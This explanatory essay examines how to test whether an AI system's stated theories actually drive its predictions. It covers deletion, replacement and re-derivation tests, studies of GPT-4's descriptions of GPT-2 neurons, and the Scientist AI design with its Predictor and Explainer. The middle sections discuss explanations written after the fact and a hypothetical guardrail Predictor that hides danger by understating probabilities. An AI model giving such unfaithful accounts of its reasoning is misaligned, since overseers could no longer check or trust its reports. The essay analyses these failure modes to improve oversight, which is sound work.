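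Small decisions about scoring changed the results substantially. In the first version of their paper, Zaman and Srivastava counted any change in the model's confidence, up or down, as evidence that the explanation was faithful. Replacing text with dots then scored 0.280 for Gemma on checking facts, compared with 0.893 in the published version, which counts only falls. An unfaithful explanation may have been lowering the model's confidence, so that removing it produced a large rise. Zaman and Srivastava first found paraphrasing the most reliable test and concluded that all the tests often failed to beat chance. In the published version, paraphrasing ranked last among the tests of reasoning.

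It also matters whether a test records the size of a change or only whether the answer flipped. For Qwen on fact checking, the dots test's score fell from 0.828 to 0.500 when Zaman and Srivastava counted only flipped answers. This supports measuring how much the seed system's probability changes rather than only checking whether it still predicts a sprout.

However, an inspector must usually pass or fail a single theory, and rarely has a pair of explanations with one known to be faithful. A test can rank 89% of pairs correctly and still have no good threshold for passing a theory, because an unfaithful explanation of an easy question may score higher than a faithful explanation of a hard one. Diagnosticity therefore does not measure a test's false-alarm rate or miss rate.

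Some researchers instead treat human judgments as the correct verdicts. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compares human labels with a score based on removing reasoning steps, and concludes that such scores fail to detect unfaithfulness where the models' answers are wrong. Some of the benchmark's label codes also record whether the model's answer was correct, but the documentation conflicted with the data about which codes meant correct, so the researchers had to settle this from the data. Jacovi and Goldberg raise a deeper objection, that people can't judge faithfulness by inspection.

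### Descriptions of single neurons

In one well-documented case, researchers applied both families of test to the same statements, which described neurons, the small units that make up a neural network. Each neuron produces a number, called its activation, for every piece of text the network processes. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. The description "days of the week", for example, would mean that the neuron is active when the text mentions a day of the week.

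The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* outlines the method. GPT-4 read pieces of text with a neuron's activations and wrote a description of the neuron. It then simulated the activations of a neuron that fit the description. The score was the correlation between the simulated and real activations, so a score of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together. This is a re-derivation test in which the evaluator predicts a number for each piece of text.

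OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons, but only about 1,700 (0.6%) scored 0.8 or higher. Scores improved when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions, and larger models generally wrote better ones. GPT-4's descriptions were still worse than those written by people.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They wrote sentences containing words that fitted each description, and the neuron was active for 64% of those words on average. They also searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron, and the description covered 50% of those words on average. The neuron described as "days of the week" was active for "Wednesday" but not for "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia.

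The original score could miss such errors because of how OpenAI chose the texts. It used ten for each neuron, five with the highest activations and five at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only for "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". The error shows only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If a share n of all texts do, the probability of this is:

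1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of catching the error is about 0.5%, so the description would almost certainly get a perfect score even though it is wrong about half of what it covers. The same could happen if a tester checked the rule "seeds sprout when watered daily, whatever the light" on randomly chosen seeds, nearly all of which were in the light.

Huang and colleagues avoided this by drawing test cases from the description itself. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) takes a similar approach to explanations of how a system acts. Under this approach, an explanation that makes only a few simple claims gets easier tests than one that describes a broad policy, so the paper scores informativeness separately.

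For the intervention test, Huang and colleagues chose tasks that depend on a particular concept. To test a neuron thought to carry the concept of a year, for example, they would give the model "The year after 2023 is" but set the neuron to the activation it has for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron controls the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024. They did this for groups of neurons with similar descriptions and counted how often the answer changed as expected.

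On most tasks, choosing neurons by their descriptions worked no better than choosing them at random, though descriptions about numbers did somewhat better. Choosing neurons whose actual activations followed the concept worked far better than either method. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that followed the concept most closely accounted for about 80% of the effect. This comparison shows that the intervention could detect an effect where one existed, so the poor result for the descriptions was not just a failure of the test.

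The result for individual neurons is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing one neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. But if a concept is spread over hundreds of neurons, changing one may not alter the behaviour, even if that neuron normally contributes to it. They also distinguish between the information a neuron encodes and the information the model uses. A description of when a neuron is active may be accurate without identifying anything that affects the output, and only an intervention can test whether it does.

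Vague wording in the descriptions also caused problems. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could cover all Italian food or only pizza toppings. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations. Writing a theory about seeds this way would also make it less ambiguous, though people might find it harder to read.

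These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old. They also test the tests more than they test any system's account of itself, because GPT-4 was describing neurons in GPT-2. Later work is closer to self-description. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to describe, among other things, which inputs activate features inside a network. Models learned to explain their own computations more accurately than other models could explain them. But even a perfect description of this kind would not drive the computation, since the model writes it separately.

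### False alarms and misses for stated theories

The table lists how each test can go wrong for a stated theory, along with the nearest thing to a measured error rate.

| Test | How it can produce a false alarm | How it can produce a miss | Nearest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the theory | The system works out the theory again from its data | The system reacts to the missing text, or a developer has gamed the score | Ranked 59% to 89% of pairs correctly in three tasks, using dots |
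| Replace the theory | The system notices the false theory and corrects it | The system follows any claim in its prompt | Ranked 40% to 61% of pairs correctly, using inserted mistakes |
| Re-derive the predictions | The evaluator can't apply the theory, or already knows what it states | The theory summarizes predictions that the system made another way | Among neuron descriptions that scored at least 0.8, 36% of the words covered did not activate the neuron |

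None of these figures gives the tests' error rate on a general theory that a system states and then applies to many cases. The pairs concerned explanations of single answers, and inserting a mistake in an explanation is a weaker edit than replacing a theory with one that implies a different prediction. The neuron figure shows how inaccurate a description can be and still pass, but no description could have driven a neuron's activity.

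A developer could measure the tests' error rates by building two kinds of seed system. In one, a first model reads the 20 records and writes a rule, and a second model predicts from the rule alone. In the other, a model predicts from the records and writes a rule afterwards. Suppose the developer builds 100 of each. If a replacement test fails 10 of the systems that have to use their rules, its false-alarm rate is 10%. If it passes 30 of the systems that write their rules afterwards, its miss rate is 30%.

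Even knowing those rates, an inspector can't work out how likely a passing system is to rely on its theories without also knowing how common such systems are. If half of all systems rely on their theories, a system that passes has a 75% chance of being one of them (0.45 out of 0.60). If only a tenth do, the chance is 25% (0.09 out of 0.36).

The false-alarm rate from this experiment would probably be too low. The model that predicts from the rule alone has no records, so it can't re-derive a deleted rule or detect that a replacement contradicts the data. Both abilities are major sources of false alarms in a system that has access to its data and its theory together. To measure these false alarms, the developer would need a system that could predict directly from the records but is known to use its written rule instead. Training might encourage a system to use the rule, but the developer would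 then need a reliable test to confirm that the training had worked.

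## Applying both tests to the Scientist AI design

A valuable control for both families of test would be a system that demonstrably uses a written theory even though it could predict directly from its data. The Scientist AI design comes close. It can answer in two ways. In one, a program calculates the answer from probabilities the system has assigned to written statements, so anyone who can inspect the program knows the last step of the computation. In the other, a neural network produces the answer in one step, without intermediate written statements.

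### The Predictor and the Explainer

The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divides Scientist AI into a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which answers questions. Users would get a summary explanation with each answer. A person or another AI could then ask for more detail on why each argument holds, as scientists do in peer review. The extra detail would help a reader judge whether the theory is sound, but it comes from the same system and, like the summary, may have little to do with how the system reached its answer.

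Bengio and colleagues divide the work differently in the 2026 version. (Several of them work at LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded.) Their Predictor assigns a probability to any true-or-false statement, given other statements. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from updating a set of starting beliefs on all the training data.

The training data distinguishes what people claim from what is true. If someone writes in a gardening manual that seeds sprout in the dark, the data records only that they wrote it. Whether the claim is true is unobserved, so the Predictor has to estimate the probability that seeds do sprout in the dark.

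The Explainer is a second trained model. Given a query, it proposes a few unobserved statements that might account for the answer, sometimes linked in a chain. The Predictor then evaluates whether they are true. Bengio and colleagues compare such a statement to a proof sketch. A Predictor's prediction about whether a mathematical conjecture is true may be uncertain at first but become more confident once it has a good sketch to evaluate.

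In the seed example, the Explainer might propose the rule "seeds sprout when watered daily, whatever the light". Suppose the Predictor gives this rule a probability of 0.7. It gives the watered seed in the dark a 0.9 chance of sprouting if the rule is true and a 0.2 chance if the rule is false. The average, weighted by the probability of the rule, is:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69

With many statements, calculating the average exactly would take too long, so the system estimates it by sampling. It draws a truth value for each statement according to the Predictor's probabilities, records the resulting prediction, and repeats this many times. The estimate would typically be off by about 0.01 with 1,000 draws, compared with about 0.07 with 20.

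The Predictor can also skip the averaging and return a number directly. Bengio and colleagues compare this to quick intuition and expect such answers to be less coherent and less reliable on unfamiliar queries. They use the same symbol for the final prediction in both modes. The system can also return the Explainer's statements with its number, so a user who sees 0.69 next to the watering rule may not know whether the rule was used to calculate it.

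### The argument from training

Bengio and colleagues argue that, because of how the system is trained, its expressed reasoning "must actually contribute to predictive accuracy". When the system averages over the Explainer's statements, its answer depends on the probabilities that the Predictor gives them. If the answer is wrong, training corrects those probabilities as well.

They add that training penalizes incoherent probabilities. The training objective measures how far the Predictor's probabilities are from the posterior's, and it reaches zero only when they all match. The posterior obeys the laws of probability, so if the Predictor's answers contradict one another, at least one is wrong and the objective stays above zero.

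This is meant to catch explanations that sound reasonable but don't support their conclusion. Suppose the Predictor is used as a guardrail to check whether another AI would do harm by opening an email attachment. It gives a probability of 0.9 to "the attachment contains malware" and 0.8 to harm if it does. The overall probability of harm must then be at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the Predictor reports 0.05, it contradicts its own explanation. To hide the danger consistently, it would also have to understate the probability of malware or of the resulting harm, which could contradict its answers to related questions.

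The penalty makes it harder for a Predictor to combine a false answer with a sound explanation. It provides less support for the claim that stated theories drive predictions, partly because corrections pass through the written statements only when the system has averaged over them. When the network answers directly, there are no statements for them to pass through.

Bengio and colleagues define a Predictor as a function that gives each query a probability, and their objective also scores only those probabilities. Two Predictors that give the same probabilities therefore get the same score, even if one works through the watering rule and the other counts sprouted seeds. The method may affect how quickly a network learns, but it doesn't affect the score once the probabilities are right.

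A statement may improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to its meaning. For example, the network might treat the watering rule as a sign that the batch is healthy. Bengio and colleagues reply that the same statement has to help explain many different observations, including measurements, translations and contradictory claims, so a meaning private to the network would fit some of them badly. This is plausible, but they present it as an assumption for developers to test.

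Scientist AI's designers also admit that the Predictor may have beliefs it cannot put into words. These would exist only in the network's internal activity and could influence its answers without appearing in any of the Explainer's statements. Getting a model to report what it represents internally is a known problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which the designers claim to have solved only in part.

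Bengio and colleagues argue that their safety case doesn't need a full solution, because a hidden process that pursued a harmful goal would have to cause coordinated errors across many safety questions. They expect training to produce a Predictor with such a process very rarely. Even if they are right, an inspector could not use this argument to determine whether a particular theory produced a particular prediction.

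The paper reports no experiments, and most of the checks it suggests concern the meaning of statements. Developers could test whether the Predictor distinguishes "seeds sprout in the dark" from "the manual says that seeds sprout in the dark", whether a statement keeps its probability when paraphrased or translated, and whether two contradictory statements both get high probabilities. They could separately test the safety case by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar training scores.

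None of these checks involves changing a theory to see whether the answer changes, or giving the theory to an independent evaluator. The paraphrase check would still be useful as a control in an intervention test.

### Comparing the direct answer with the average

A tester can check the Predictor for coherence using only its own answers. In the seed example, she asks in separate queries for the probability of the rule, the probability of sprouting if the rule is true, and the probability of sprouting if it is false. Together, these answers imply a 0.69 probability of sprouting. She then asks directly whether the seed will sprout. If the Predictor answers 0.40, its four answers can't all be right.

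She can find this conflict without knowing whether the seed sprouted, but the check does not show which answer is wrong. The direct answer may be too low, or the Predictor may be too confident in the rule. If the rule had a probability of about 0.29 instead of 0.7, the average would match the direct answer of 0.40.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, ran this check on seven current language models, none trained as a Scientist AI. In one item, the model read several reports on whether a textile plant would close, along with the track records of their sources. It had to estimate the probability that the plant would close, the probability that one source, a newspaper, was careful, and the probabilities of closure if the newspaper was careful and if it was careless. The correct answers satisfy 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. The model received each question separately, so it couldn't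 adjust one answer to fit another.

Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and the average in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points when the probabilities are near 50%, and the gap between 0.40 and 0.69 is 1.2. The average gap was 0.08 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, or less than two percentage points for each. The largest was 0.37, for Claude Haiku 5.5. Current models can be fairly coherent without special training, at least on short, self-contained problems like these.

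In all seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors, so a large gap can be used to flag an unreliable answer. This is partly arithmetic, since two answers far apart can't both be close to the truth. Which answer was worse depended on the model. When Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a gap of more than 0.5, the average was closer to the truth in 16 of 25 cases (64%). For Haiku, it was closer in only 9 of 32 (28%).

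Across all cases, the average was closer to the truth than the direct answer 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model. Bengio and colleagues hope that averaging over statements will improve the Predictor's answers. In models without their training, it usually didn't, so a tester shouldn't assume that the answer calculated from the theory is more accurate than the direct answer.

The wording of the questions also affects the gap. Potash asked some of them in three different ways. Haiku's gap typically varied by 0.64 between wordings, which is enough to turn a probability of 0.69 into 0.54 or 0.81. Gemini and GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the same average gap of 0.26, but GLM's gaps mostly cancelled out across wordings, while more of Gemini's persisted. These estimates have wide margins of error because they come from only 83 comparisons per model. Because wording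 affects the gap, a tester should rephrase her questions several times before concluding that two answers conflict.

A Predictor can also pass the coherence check when the theory has no bearing on its answer. Suppose it gives the seed a 0.40 chance of sprouting whether or not the watering rule is true. The average is then 0.40 whatever the probability of the rule, which matches the direct answer. The check is informative only when the theory affects the prediction, so Potash used only items in which the correct predictions differed by at least 0.10 to 0.15 depending on whether the unobserved statement was true.

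Training a system to be consistent can make its theories and predictions agree without making the predictions depend on the theories. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose such training for language models generally. In one of their examples, a model predicts the positions of planets, states the law behind its predictions, and is scored on how many of those predictions the law reproduces. This amounts to using a re-derivation test as a training objective.

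The model can improve its score by changing the law to fit its predictions or its predictions to fit the law. Pres and colleagues see uses for both kinds of training. But if only the law changes, it summarizes the model's computation better while the computation stays the same. They also require the law to be simpler than the system it explains, because otherwise it could just list the predictions. They warn that a model may become consistent in useless ways, such as giving answers so cautious that they never contradict one another.

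The Scientist AI objective rules out useless answers of this kind because the probabilities must also match the posterior. It doesn't rule out a network that first gets 0.69 by counting seeds and then works backwards. If the network has given the rule a probability of 0.7 and the seed a 0.9 chance of sprouting if the rule is true, it can make the numbers agree by setting the chance of sprouting if the rule is false to (0.69 − 0.7 × 0.9)/0.3 = 0.20. All four numbers may be correct even though the network didn't use the rule to get 0.69.

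### Why deletion fails for a coherent Predictor

Bengio and colleagues do not discuss intervention tests, but their design poses a problem for these tests if training succeeds completely and the Predictor matches the posterior on every query. Averaging over the watering rule and answering directly would then both give 0.69. If a tester deleted the rule, the system would answer directly and its prediction would not change.

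The rule then gets a comprehensiveness score of zero, even if the system had calculated the original 0.69 by averaging over the rule. A score of zero normally counts against a theory. Better training makes the effect of deletion smaller. A change in the prediction after deleting the rule would show that the Predictor was incoherent, which is a fault in this design.

Replacing the rule has the same problem if the Predictor assigns its own probability to the replacement. Suppose the Explainer had proposed "this batch of seeds is fresh". The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.5, and gives the seed a 0.88 chance of sprouting if it is true and 0.50 if it is false. The average is again 0.69 (0.44 + 0.25). A coherent Predictor reaches the same answer whichever statement the Explainer proposes.

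Neither statement drives the 0.69, because either one leads to the same number. The answer depends on the probabilities attached to the statements, so a tester has to change those.

She could tell the Predictor that the rule is false, and its answer should fall from 0.69 to 0.20. This change would show that the Predictor's answers reflect how the rule bears on the seed, but not how the system calculated 0.69 when it hadn't been told whether the rule was true. A system that never averages over written rules would also answer 0.20 if it matched the posterior, because 0.20 is the correct answer to the new question.

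Telling it that the rule is true has the same weakness. The answer rises to 0.90, and simple algebra gives the size of the change. If y is the seed sprouting and T is the rule, any coherent Predictor satisfies:

p(y | T) − p(y) = [1 − p(T)] × [p(y | T) − p(y | not T)]

Here, that is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, the difference between 0.90 and 0.69. The change is the same whether the system averages or answers directly.

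To tell the two modes apart, the tester has to intervene after the Predictor has judged the rule but before the program calculates the average. For example, she can replace the rule's probability of 0.7 with 0.2 and leave everything else unchanged. The average becomes 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34. A direct answer stays at 0.69 because it doesn't use the replaced probability. The table shows how a fully coherent system would respond to each test in the two modes.

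| What the tester does | The system averages over the rule | The system answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Deletes the rule | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Replaces it with "this batch of seeds is fresh" | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Tells the Predictor that the rule is false | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Overrides the rule's probability with 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

Asking more questions would not help, since both systems give the correct posterior probability every time. The tester needs access to the calculation itself.

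The override shows only that the rule's probability affected the final number. The network still produced the 0.9 and the 0.2 directly, and it may have got them by applying the rule or by counting seeds and working backwards.

Real Predictors will make mistakes, and these can show how a system reached its answer. If the average is 0.69, the direct answer is 0.40, and the system reports 0.69, it probably averaged. DeepSeek V4-Pro made a mistake of this kind in Potash's experiment. It read a table of 300 batteries from two production lines and had to estimate how many would keep their capacity if a technician charged them slowly, whichever line they came from. Technicians had mostly used slow charging on batteries from the better line, so the model needed to consider each line separately.

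When asked about each line, the model gave the right figures, which combine to give the correct answer of 0.605. But its direct answer was 0.6735, the share of slowly charged batteries in the table that had kept their capacity (132 of 196). The direct answer evidently came from this simple share and not from the figures for each line. This is only one answer to one item, but the match to four decimal places makes any other explanation unlikely. A better-trained model would leave fewer clues like this.

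If the Predictor is coherent, its mode may not matter to an inspector. When she discovers that the watering rule is false, she can tell the Predictor, and it will correctly lower its answer to 0.20 in either mode. But she can check coherence on only some queries, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a Predictor with finite training may still be overconfident on rare ones. If the system always averages, she at least knows that the probabilities she inspected went into the answer, even on a query that nobody has tested.

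### Combining the two tests

A re-derivation test also needs adjustment, because Scientist AI isn't certain of its theories. An evaluator who reads only the watering rule will probably assume it is true and give the seed a 0.9 chance of sprouting. The system's answer is 0.69, so the evaluator seems to be wrong by 0.21 despite applying the rule exactly as the Predictor does.

The simplest solution is to compare his 0.9 with the Predictor's answer on the assumption that the rule is true. The tester could also tell him that the rule has a probability of 0.7 and ask for two estimates, one if it is true and one if it is false. If he says 0.85 and 0.30, the weighted average is 0.685, close to the Predictor's 0.69. The match is partly luck, because his first estimate was too low and his second too high, so the tester should report the two estimates separately. She should not give him the Predictor's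 own 0.9 and 0.2, because he would then only be doing arithmetic.

The table lists the four possible results when a tester edits a theory and also gives the original to an evaluator. The prediction "follows the edit" if it moves towards what the edited theory implies.

| Prediction follows the edit | Evaluator reproduces the predictions | What the result supports | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
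| Yes | Yes | The theory drives the predictions and contains most of what they depend on | The system follows any claim in its input, and wrote the theory afterwards as a good summary |
| Yes | No | The theory has some influence but leaves out a good deal | The evaluator can't apply the theory, or the edit only made the system less certain |
| No | Yes | The theory describes the predictions without producing them | The system rejected the edit, or the evaluator already knew the answers |
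| No | No | The theory neither produces nor describes the predictions | The system rejected the edit and the evaluator failed to apply the theory |

Passing both tests is the best result for the theory, but a coherent Predictor could also pass by answering directly, without using the theory. In the intervention test, if the tester states the edited rule as a fact, the Predictor is correctly answering a new question. In the re-derivation test, the evaluator can reproduce the predictions from the original rule if it summarizes the records well. Overriding the rule's probability would show whether the system had averaged over the rule to make its original predictions.

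When the prediction follows the edit but the evaluator can't reproduce it, the theory may be one of several that the system used. Suppose the Explainer proposed one statement about water and another about the age of the seeds. An evaluator who reads only the first will be wrong about old seeds, even if the system averaged over both. The tester should give the evaluator all the proposed statements before concluding that the system relies on something unstated.

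If the evaluator succeeds but editing the theory leaves the prediction unchanged, it would often be wrong to conclude that Scientist AI composed the theory after making the prediction. A coherent Predictor gives this result whenever the tester only deletes the theory. It can also do so when she replaces the theory, because it assigns the replacement a probability. If several seeds in the table sprouted in the dark, it might give "seeds sprout only in the light" a probability of 0.02. The false rule then has almost no effect on the average, as it should under this design.

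Failure on both tests is the strongest evidence against the theory, though both tests may have failed for unrelated reasons. The tester can check this by making the system average over the theory and then repeating both tests. If the answer still doesn't change when she overrides the theory's probability, something is wrong with her procedure or the program. If the answer does change but the evaluator still can't re-derive it, the theory may be too vague for anyone else to apply.

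### An experiment

A developer could run both tests on a small version of the design. Bengio and colleagues do not plan to build Scientist AI from an existing language model, but they suggest that fine-tuning one on their objective could provide evidence about the approach. A simpler version would use one language model to propose statements, another to assign probabilities, and a short program to calculate the average. The developer would learn more about the tests than about Scientist AI from this simpler version, since neither model would have had the proposed training.

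The developer has to fix the theories before drawing the queries, because the Explainer normally tailors its proposals to the query and could leak the answer. She could prepare 50 tables of records on different subjects, have the Explainer propose theories for each, and save the text. She would then draw eight new queries for each table, or 400 in total. For half of these, the theory should imply a different answer from the one given by counting similar records.

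The system then answers every query three times: once directly, once by averaging over the saved theories, and once in whichever mode it would normally choose. For each answer, the program logs the mode, the statements, their probabilities and the final number. Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to keep no memory from one query to the next, so earlier runs can't affect later ones.

The developer should also verify the log. She can override a theory's probability in a random sample of runs and calculate what the average should become. In the seed example, an answer logged as an average should change from 0.69 to 0.34, and one logged as direct should not change.

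Suppose it moves to 0.62 instead. That is a fifth of the implied shift (0.07/0.35), which suggests the system mixes the two modes and gives the average a weight of about 0.2. If the mean shift across all 400 queries is also a fifth of the implied shift, the system may mix the modes every time, or it may average on one query in five and answer directly on the rest. She could tell which by looking at each query separately.

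Next she compares the direct answer with the average for each query, using three wordings of every question. If the direct answer and the average differ by more than rewording can explain, the answer in the system's normal mode is a second indication of how it was working. If they agree, she can tell which mode it used only from the log and the override. She should report these two groups of queries separately.

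For the intervention test, each theory needs two paraphrases and a rival theory that fits the same records but implies clearly different answers. An unrelated true statement of similar length would show how much new text changes the prediction regardless of its content.

A tester should test each edited theory in two ways, first letting the Predictor assign the theory a probability and then telling the Predictor to treat the theory as true. If the prediction changes only in the second case, the Predictor probably assigns the edited theory a low probability. If it changes in neither case, the Predictor may be unable to apply the edited theory, or may be ignoring statements in its input.

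The evaluators should include people as well as language models unrelated to the system, with a separate group providing the no-theory baseline. They don't see the records or the predictions, and nobody tells them which theories are originals, paraphrases or rivals. Their answers should change when they read a rival theory, which would confirm that they are using the text.

The eight queries about each table share records and theories, so they are not independent. The developer should therefore calculate her margins of error from the 50 tables, not the 400 queries. She should also write down in advance how large a shift and how large a gain over the baseline would count as a pass.

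Forcing the system to average shows how often each test gives a false alarm, and forcing it to answer directly shows how often each test misses. Unlike a model that predicts from a rule alone, this system has its records and its theories at the same time. If a test cannot distinguish the two forced modes, its results on the system's normal answers are weak evidence.

The experiment would not show how the network arrived at the 0.9 probability that the seed sprouts if the rule is true. The developer could ask the Explainer to explain that number, perhaps with a statement about how water softens the seed coat, and test the new statement in the same way. But the Predictor would have to assign probabilities to that statement too, and however far she continued, the last probabilities in the chain would come directly from the network.
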